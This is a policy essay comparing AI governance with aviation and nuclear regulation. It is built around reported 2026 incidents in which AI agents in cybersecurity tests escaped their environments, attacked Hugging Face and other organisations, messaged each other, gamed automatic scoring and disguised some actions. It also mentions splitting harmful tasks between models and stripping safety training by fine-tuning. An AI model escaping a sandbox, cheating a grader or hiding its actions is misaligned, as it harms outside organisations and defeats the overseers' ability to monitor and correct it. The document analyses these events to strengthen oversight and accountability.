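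Europe has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which seems to fit better. But a model that OpenAI had never put on the market did most of the damage, and it is unclear how far the reporting duty covers such models. The Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Aviation learned from the United crew's escape only after TWA's passengers had died, so near misses and break-ins without injuries are the obvious place to start.

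### The tests that reached real companies

In a typical cybersecurity test, a model has to break into a mock target and retrieve a piece of hidden text. Developers switch off the usual safeguards to see what the model can do. In several tests in 2026, the models left the exercise and entered the systems of unrelated organisations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | OpenAI, on its own systems | Anthropic, in environments built by the security company Irregular | AISI, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 |
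| Who noticed | Hugging Face spotted the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its models | Anthropic, by searching old records | AISI |
| Whom they told | Hugging Face and the public, on 21 July | Irregular and the affected organisations from 27 July; the public on 30 July | The public, on 4 August |
| Who investigated | OpenAI with outside advisers; METR and Redwood Research on part of it; California's attorney general | Anthropic, with Irregular's help; METR | AISI reported it; Anthropic planned its own assessment |

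OpenAI had early warnings. By its own account, an internal team saw a model reach the internet without permission in late May, and saw copies of the model leaving each other messages. On 4 July this activity caused an outage. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume. The staff leading this response did not know what the internal team had seen.

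The models soon found new ways out and attacked Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the cause, more than seven weeks after the first warning. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

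Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched its old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Staff found the first three incidents within two days. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything.

The search missed a fourth incident, a break-in in January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. The break-in might still be unknown if OpenAI had not made its disclosure. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

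Mission Local reports that Meta also disclosed an incident, and that Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR had documented dozens more cases at the main AI companies in which agents clearly violated people's intentions, though most did not involve attacks on outsiders. Such cases are closer to the near misses reported to ASRS than to accidents, and METR wants companies to log them systematically.

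### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The models repeatedly wrote that everything they saw was part of a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they believed it.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 at points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed biased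 reasoning and recklessness in its models, as well as the open connection.

The revision matters because a company that blames the connection will close it and carry on, while one that blames the model also has to check its other models, as the FAA would check other aircraft of the same design. Anthropic ran this check in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true. In aviation, the regulator would decide whether the remaining defect needed fixing before further use, but here Anthropic decides.

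The NTSB tries to avoid premature explanations by publishing facts first. Its preliminary report usually appears within about a month and doesn't name a cause, while the final report often takes a year or more. Anthropic deserves credit for publicly correcting itself within two months, but the July account gave readers a more comforting explanation than the evidence supported.

### METR's inquiry and an aviation inquiry

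Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the OpenAI incident on the company's premises. According to METR (2026), they planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete records. They took no payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

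*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 copies of the models, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly looking for a way to cheat the test's automatic scoring, often because their assigned task was impossible. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained actions the models had disguised, all on a small scale. Investigators of AI incidents may first have to establish whether the record is genuine, whereas air accident investigators can normally trust the flight recorder.

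The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI investigated the problem and planned to fix it. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI has publicly explained why the warning in May did not reach the people who restarted the tests in July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that the company has not disclosed some matters.

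The NTSB would probably have treated that question as central. It chooses its own scope, can compel witnesses and documents, and examines managers and regulators as well as equipment. It relies on manufacturers and airlines for expertise and invites them to help establish the facts, but it keeps their lawyers and insurers out, and its own staff write the analysis.

California's attorney general can also demand answers about what happened in May, but his office can take OpenAI to court. The company's employees therefore have good reason to consult a lawyer before they explain what they saw, and engineers at other companies may learn little from their answers. A separate investigator is meant to prevent this situation.

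METR's agreement with Anthropic was broader. It gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to records from outside the period of the incidents. It also allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. But either company could have refused an inquiry altogether. On the LessWrong forum, a commenter on a copy of the OpenAI investigation called for "NTSB-level access", imposed by law if companies don't offer it.

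Speed is the best argument for the current approach. METR and Redwood published on 26 August, eight days before OpenAI released Astra. An inquiry lasting a year would have reported on models that nobody used any more. An AI investigation board could publish the facts within weeks and the causes later. The NTSB already issues urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation. METR's proposal, published on its website a week after OpenAI's disclosure, sets out which questions such inquiries should answer and what access they might need. A board could start from that list, with the legal power to require that access.

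### Getting used to warning signs

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble and carried on, as NASA had before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber seals in the shuttles' booster rockets since the programme's second flight, in 1981. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, but each time a shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to accept some erosion. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in freezing weather, but managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

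The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People gradually come to see departures from their own safety rules as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. In her account, the managers followed procedures and believed that the launch was safe. But by the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster show only that the chance of a disaster on each flight is below about one in eight.

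Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to AI developers. They identify four causes of drift: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, organisational divisions that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and overseers who grow too close to the company. They see all four in frontier AI, and some details of the 2026 incidents fit this account. OpenAI's warning stayed with one team. Anthropic had described milder recklessness in earlier system cards, then admitted that the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences could be. Anthropic's reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

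The difficulty is that any accident looks like drift in hindsight. Investigators know which warning mattered, so they can pick it out from hundreds that came to nothing. Suppose 100 organisations run dangerous projects and five have a disaster. All five had ignored warning signs, but so had 80% of the other 95, which is 76 organisations. The chance that an organisation with ignored warnings has a disaster is then

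5 / (5 + 76) ≈ 6%

compared with 5% for organisations in general. A study of the five disasters would find ignored warnings every time, although they predict almost nothing. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters as their cases, so their evidence can't rule this out. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full record exists only after a failure, and that the changes they see at AI companies could also be signs of learning.

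This objection does not apply to some criticism of NASA, which relies only on what people could have known at the time. The presidential commission on the accident counted 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer, four of which had seal damage. Every colder launch had seal damage. Anybody could have made that comparison before the last flight, but in the debate the night before, the engineers did not compare the flights that had seal damage with those that had none.

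After the incident, OpenAI drew a similar graph, which shows unauthorised communication between copies of a model becoming more common during a training run. Developers could track such figures during training and write down in advance what rate would make them stop. There would then be a record of whether they respected the limit, and nobody would need hindsight to judge it.

Barkett and colleagues suggest another test: comparing changes in safety rules with what prompted them. Rules that change after new safety evidence suggest learning, while rules that loosen after a competitor's launch suggest drift. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that would suit this test. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof at NASA, where the people who wanted to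 stop had to prove the danger. A few dozen false alarms will create pressure to lengthen the 30 minutes, and the company may have good reasons to do so. It should publish those reasons along with the record of alarms, so that outsiders can judge whether the change reflects learning or drift.

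## Which duties have an owner in aviation and nuclear power but not in AI

OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives its staff a clear duty to stop, but the company imposed that duty on itself and can drop it. In aviation and nuclear power, the law decides who holds such duties. The table below compares twelve of them. The aviation and nuclear entries are all assigned by American law.

In the AI columns, "Law" means binding rules assign the duty, even if they leave the holder a lot of freedom. "Voluntary" means the holder has taken on the duty and can drop it. "Shared" means several parties have a part in the duty but none can settle a disagreement. "Unassigned" means nobody holds the duty.

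| Duty | Aviation | Nuclear power | AI in the EU | AI in California | AI under US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the risk limit | FAA | NRC | Voluntary: developer, under the Code | Unassigned | Unassigned |
| List the hazards | Manufacturer | Applicant for the licence | Law: developer | Law: developer | Voluntary: developer |
| Approve the test plan | FAA | NRC | Unassigned | Unassigned | Shared: developer and federal testers |
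| Keep the test itself safe | Manufacturer | Operator | Shared: developer, contractor and evaluator | Shared: developer, contractor and evaluator | Shared: developer, contractor and evaluator |
| Qualify the evaluator | FAA | NRC | Voluntary: developer, under the Code | Unassigned | Voluntary: developer |
| Accept the residual risk | FAA | NRC | Voluntary: developer | Voluntary: developer | Voluntary: developer |
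| Permit release | FAA | NRC | Unassigned | Unassigned | Shared: developer and White House |
| Watch the system in use | Manufacturer and airline | Operator and NRC inspectors | Law: developer | Law: developer | Voluntary: developer |
| Order withdrawal | FAA | NRC | Law: European Commission | Unassigned | Law: Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Investigate | NTSB | NRC | Law: developer, then the Commission | Law: attorney general, for breaches | Voluntary: developer and invited evaluators |
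| Compensate victims | Airline, with compulsory insurance | Operator, with compulsory insurance | Law: maker of a defective product | Law: whoever a court holds responsible | Unassigned; left to state courts |
| Revise the standard | FAA | NRC | Law: Commission | Law: state legislature | Voluntary: NIST |

EU law assigns six of the twelve duties, California law assigns five, and US federal practice assigns one. None of the three makes anyone responsible for approving the test plan, keeping the test safe, qualifying the evaluator, accepting the residual risk or permitting release. At each of these steps, someone could still stop a dangerous model before it reached the public.

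### An export order used as a recall

The only legal entry in the federal column comes from a law written for another purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, days after launching them, because the government had barred foreign nationals from using them. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) describes the ban as an export control order from the Commerce Department. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, and officials approved its first customers one by one.

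The federal government can therefore use export law to get a model off the market, even though its voluntary testing programme has no such power. But export law governs who may receive a technology and provides no test of whether a model is safe enough for Americans to use.

It is just as unclear who permits a release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order also states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Yet by July officials were dictating which companies got early access, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), while a White House official said the government did not approve releases. If one of those early customers misused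 a model, the developer could blame the government for choosing the customer, and the government could say the developer decided to release it.

It has also become less clear whom the federal testers answer to. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that staff of the federal testing centre, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. This makes it harder to tell technical findings from political decisions.

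### Keeping the test itself safe

The worst nuclear accident in history, at Chernobyl in April 1986, happened during a safety test. Staff wanted to find out whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. They disabled several safety systems and ran the test at far lower power than planned, and the reactor exploded.

Before running a test that the plant's safety analysis doesn't describe, American nuclear operators have to answer the same eight questions as for a modification. If any answer is unfavourable, they have to ask the NRC for permission. To protect bystanders, aviation rules let pilots test aircraft only over open water or thinly populated areas with little air traffic. Before the official flight tests, the manufacturer has to complete the necessary ground inspections and show that the crew can escape.

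Nobody has a comparable duty for tests of an AI model's hacking ability. One company may supply the model, another may build the mock target and a third party may run the test. In Anthropic's incidents, the company and Irregular, which had built the test environments, could each have assumed the other had checked the internet connection.

The White House's September accord with AI companies includes protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The six signatories have since agreed to announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). This is progress, but each company writes its own standards, and the pledges remain voluntary.

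A simple rule would make one named person responsible for each test. Before the test starts, a program inside the test environment tries to connect to the outside world, and the test goes ahead only if the connection fails. The same person can stop the test and makes sure that monitoring is on. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 batches of tests a year and one in 200, or ten a year, has an open connection by mistake. If the check catches 95% of these, the developer would miss an average of one every two years.

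The check wouldn't stop a model from finding a new way out, as OpenAI's models did after staff closed the known routes. Cutting the network cable would be safer, but it would also make the test less realistic and easier for the model to recognise, so evaluators who want valid results may resist strict isolation. Someone other than the evaluator should probably decide how much danger a more realistic test is worth.

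### Models used only inside the developer

A manufacturer needs permission to fly a prototype even if it never sells one. The NRC also licenses about 30 research and test reactors that produce no electricity for sale, many of them at universities. In both industries, the duty begins when somebody operates the machine.

In AI, many duties begin when the developer releases the model. The EU's AI Act mostly covers models that companies put on the market, and treats purely internal use differently if it affects nobody outside the company. Executive Order 14409 counts its 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners, so there is no date to count from if the developer plans no release. But unreleased models can also do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

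California goes further than the others. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office can't require a developer to stop using a model.

Company-wide audits like those Brundage and colleagues propose could check what these summaries leave out. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

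The start of internal use is hard to define. Researchers try out a model throughout its training, and requiring approval for every experiment would bring the work to a halt. A regulator could define internal use as starting when a model can change the company's code, use its credentials or run for hours unattended. Somebody at the company already has to grant these permissions, so the regulator could attach a duty to granting them.

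### Models that another company alters or builds in

In aviation and nuclear power, a company that changes a design or supplies a part for it takes on some of the safety duties. Airlines sometimes turn old passenger jets into freighters, and a company other than the original manufacturer often designs the conversion. That company must get its own FAA approval, called a supplemental type certificate, and then report failures and support the altered aircraft. In nuclear power, suppliers of important safety parts must tell the NRC about defects that could create a substantial hazard.

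The European Commission tried to draw a similar line for general-purpose models in its 2025 guidelines. Under these, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁶, which very few companies can afford.

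Computing power is a poor measure of the danger from modifying a model. In 2023, researchers removed much of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, by training it on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents. A company that did this to a modern open model would use far less computing power than the European limit. California's main duties would probably not apply to it either, since they cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The original developer could fairly say that it had released a model with safeguards.

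When a model is built into a product, the knowledge needed for a hazard analysis can be split between companies. McDermid and colleagues mention a language model that engineers adapt to plan voyages for ships without crews. The shipping company knows the waters, the cargo and what happens if the plan is wrong, while the model's developer knows how the model was trained and where it tends to fail. Neither company is required to assemble all of this knowledge.

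The AI Act does require model developers to give such customers documentation about a model's abilities and limits. If the product counts as high-risk, its maker will also have to meet the requirements for high-risk products. Updates are a harder case, because if the developer replaces the model behind its online service, the ship gets a different planner overnight. An engine manufacturer can't replace an airliner's engines this way. A contract could require notice and let the shipping company keep the old version until it has tested the new one, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get those terms.

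### Open weights

Most duties in the table depend on somebody still being able to reach the product. When the FAA orders a repair, it can use a register to find the aircraft. But a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) doesn't know who has copied them.

The European Commission could order a developer to withdraw an open model and stop companies from offering it as a service, but it could not stop a criminal from running a copy on a private computer. The US State Department faced the same difficulty in 2013, when the group Defense Distributed put the design files for a 3D-printed plastic pistol online. The department ordered the group to take them down under export rules, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed in circulation.

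*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. A common objection to the comparison is that AI is digital and hard to detect. This objection matters most for detecting theft or copying, because inspectors can weigh uranium and check whether any is missing, but a stolen or copied model leaves the original where it was.

For models with published weights, the duty to withdraw therefore has to become a duty to test before release. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous flaw 30 days after release. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model then, and the public has been exposed for 30 days. If it has published the weights and people use them for three years, the public is exposed for three years. Before publishing, the developer should test the model as a skilled attacker would run it, with its refusals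 removed and tools added. Testing the safeguards would show little, because anyone with the weights could switch them off.

Open weights do help with some of the other duties. Any university can examine the model without asking for access, no developer can hide a bad result, and the version under test doesn't change. For a model of modest ability, these benefits may matter more than being able to recall it. The case for publishing weakens as the possible harm grows, and at present the developer alone decides when a model is too dangerous to publish.

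### Risks that no single developer creates

On 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. Both had automatic systems that warned their crews of the approaching collision. One crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although its system was instructing it to climb. The other crew also descended, as its system instructed. The warning systems had worked, but the rules did not make clear enough which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, later clarified that pilots must follow the automatic system.

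No one holds this kind of authority over AI models from different developers. Researchers at Berkeley showed in 2024 that a person could split a harmful task between two models, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model with good safeguards and the openly malicious parts to a weak one without safeguards. Testing either model alone would not have revealed the danger. Similarly, a customer banned by one developer for trying to make a weapon can open an account with another.

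Risk limits would run into the same problem. Suppose that people would accept one AI disaster every 1,000 years, and that five developers each had four models in use. If every model met that limit separately, there would be a disaster about every 50 years. The regulators who set Concorde's limits avoided this by starting with a total and dividing it among the possible failures. For AI, somebody would have to divide the total among competing companies, and each would want a larger share.

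Developers can exchange some warnings through industry groups, and an evaluator such as METR works with several companies. But METR can't require developers to change how their agents interact. This duty seems to need a public authority even if private bodies take on most of the others.

### Who accepts the risk, and who pays

People who live near a proposed American reactor can challenge its licence before a panel of NRC judges. When the FAA writes special conditions for a novel aircraft, it normally publishes them and asks for comments. These procedures often change nothing, but they give the people who will bear the risk a chance to object before an official accepts it on their behalf. The public usually learns about a frontier model's residual risk from a system card on the day of release.

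The accord with the White House will do little to change this. According to Stan, each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. That would make the review somewhat more independent of the executives, but board members still owe their duties to the company.

One danger is that the developer gets the benefit of a release but pays only part of the cost. Suppose a release would earn a company $5 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is a bad bargain for society. But if the company is worth $200 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. The release looks profitable to the company even if the law makes it pay as much as it can.

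In 1957 a US government study estimated that a severe nuclear reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year to make sure victims would get some compensation and companies would be willing to build reactors.

The act now works in layers:

1. The operator buys $500 million of insurance for each site with a large reactor.
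2. If the damage is greater, the operators of all the country's large reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments.
3. The two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Above that, the industry's liability ends and Congress decides what to do.

After a serious accident, the operator is liable even if it was careful, and victims have to show only that the accident harmed them. The insurance also covers builders and suppliers, so victims don't have to find out whose part failed. Many other countries reach a similar result by making the operator the only party that victims can sue. Within days of the accident at Three Mile Island, insurers were paying the living expenses of evacuated families.

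The second layer also gives every operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety, which helps explain why rival utilities let INPO inspect them. Critics object that the upper limit is a hidden subsidy, and they have a point, because it caps what companies pay for the disasters that people fear most. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, several times what the American pool could pay.

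### Liability and insurance for AI

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face, a company, recover the cost of the break-in. The directive also doesn't require makers to carry insurance, so a victim could win in court against a firm that can't pay.

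California's SB 53 gives victims of a catastrophe no new right to sue, so they rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. Since January 2026, a developer there can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted on its own. At the federal level, the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This would apply well to the break-ins of 2026, but it would do less for the victims of a customer who deliberately used a model as a weapon.

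Insurers haven't filled the gap. They have little data on past losses, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. In 2025 several American insurers asked for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject such requests quickly, so that companies at least know whether they are covered. They also propose that governments buy only from frontier developers with explicit insurance for AI risks.

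Cristian Trout, whose work Hatz reviews, argues for copying much of the nuclear liability scheme. Frontier developers alone would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they had been careless, and they would have to carry insurance. A shared pool would be hard to fund because there are so few developers. Five companies would have to promise $3.2 billion each to match the $16 billion nuclear pool, and even that would be far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars at which OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts.

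It would also be harder to prove who caused the damage. A radioactive cloud comes from a known site, but after a biological attack, investigators might never learn whether the attacker used a model, or whose it was. Making the operator pay works when there is an operator to find, which is true of an agent that escapes from a developer's servers but often not of an open model. This is a good example of Hatz's main argument, that a nuclear policy can be instructive even when it doesn't transfer.

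The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested a way to make developers pay for disasters too large to compensate. When a model causes smaller harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. This would give developers a reason to avoid near misses, but it could also lead them to hide any that occur, so the scheme would work badly without compulsory reporting.

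### A disputed score ten days before launch

In this hypothetical case, nobody has the final say on whether a model passes its safety evaluation. A developer plans to launch the model in ten days. The developer's framework permits release if the safeguards let through fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. An outside evaluator tries 300 and reports that six succeeded, or 2%. The developer's staff read the six answers and object that four contain only information found in textbooks. By their count, only two requests succeeded, or 0.7%, and the model passes.

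The evaluator replies that choosing the right facts from a textbook and putting them in order is exactly the help a novice needs. Both positions are reasonable. Nobody approved the test plan, so nobody had to decide beforehand what would count as a dangerous answer.

Statistics won't settle the dispute. With six failures in 300 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.3%. With two, it could be from 0.2% to 2.4%. Both ranges include 1%. If the rate is about 2%, narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 750 trials in total. At 30 trials a day, the evaluator would need another 15 days, and the two sides would still disagree about textbook answers.

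The evaluator can publish its result if its contract allows, but the developer can remove the six answers from the report as dangerous information. That is sensible but leaves readers unable to judge who is right. Seeking a second opinion may not help, because developers grant access one release at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Governments can also obstruct testing. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

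Federal testers might have their own result, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the government's earlier agreements for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not provide for public transparency. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the newer framework was still secret in September. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a 2% failure rate would worry the government. The White House could restrict the first customers, and the Commerce Department might find grounds for an export order, but neither would rule on the six answers.

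In California, the attorney general could sue the developer for breaking its own framework, but would have to prove, long after the launch, that the evaluator's count was the right one. The European Commission has the strongest position, because it can test the model itself and order its withdrawal. But it too would judge the model after release, against a 1% limit and a definition that the developer had written.

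So the developer's leadership decides, and the model launches on time. The model may well be safe, but the leadership settled a dispute to which it was a party, with a launch date at stake.

An aircraft manufacturer agrees the acceptance criteria with the FAA before the test. If they still disagree later, FAA staff record both positions in an issue paper, and the aircraft is held until the agency decides. AI developers and evaluators could copy part of this without a new law by naming a referee in their contract and agreeing not to launch the model until the referee decides. A stubborn evaluator could then delay a safe model over a weak objection, so the referee should have a short deadline, perhaps five days.

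### Should some duties stay unassigned?

There is a reasonable argument for leaving some duties in the table without an owner. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. An agency that had to approve test plans today would still have to choose a method, and evaluators would then have less reason to try others. Officials who expect blame for an accident but no credit for a useful product might also refuse approval too often. The restrictions of June 2026 support this worry. The government had the power to act before it had published criteria for using it, and NBC Palm Springs reported confusion and frustration among technology companies.

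Waiting can include gathering evidence, as it does under California's approach, which Ziosi et al. defend in the Carnegie Endowment's report.

But a decision still gets made when nobody is assigned to make it. In the invented dispute, which had no official referee, the party with the most to gain settled the question without waiting for the science to improve. Uncertainty about how to measure a danger is also no reason to leave open who pays if it occurs, who checks the internet connection before a test, or what happens to a launch while experts disagree, because none of those duties depends on a reliable test of a model's virology skills.

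Approving test plans and setting a numerical risk limit do depend on the science, so the case for waiting is stronger for these two duties. Even so, a regulator could be made responsible for both decisions without a fixed method, and be required to publish its reasons each time. For developers, this would be slower and less predictable than a clear rule, but more predictable than the events of June.

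In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress assigned the duty to compensate victims of reactor accidents, 18 years before anyone could calculate how likely such accidents were. It set the act to expire after ten years so that legislators would have to review it, and in 1975 they began to replace the government's share of the cover with payments from the industry. An AI law could also include an expiry date, preferably one sooner than Price-Anderson's current date of 2065.
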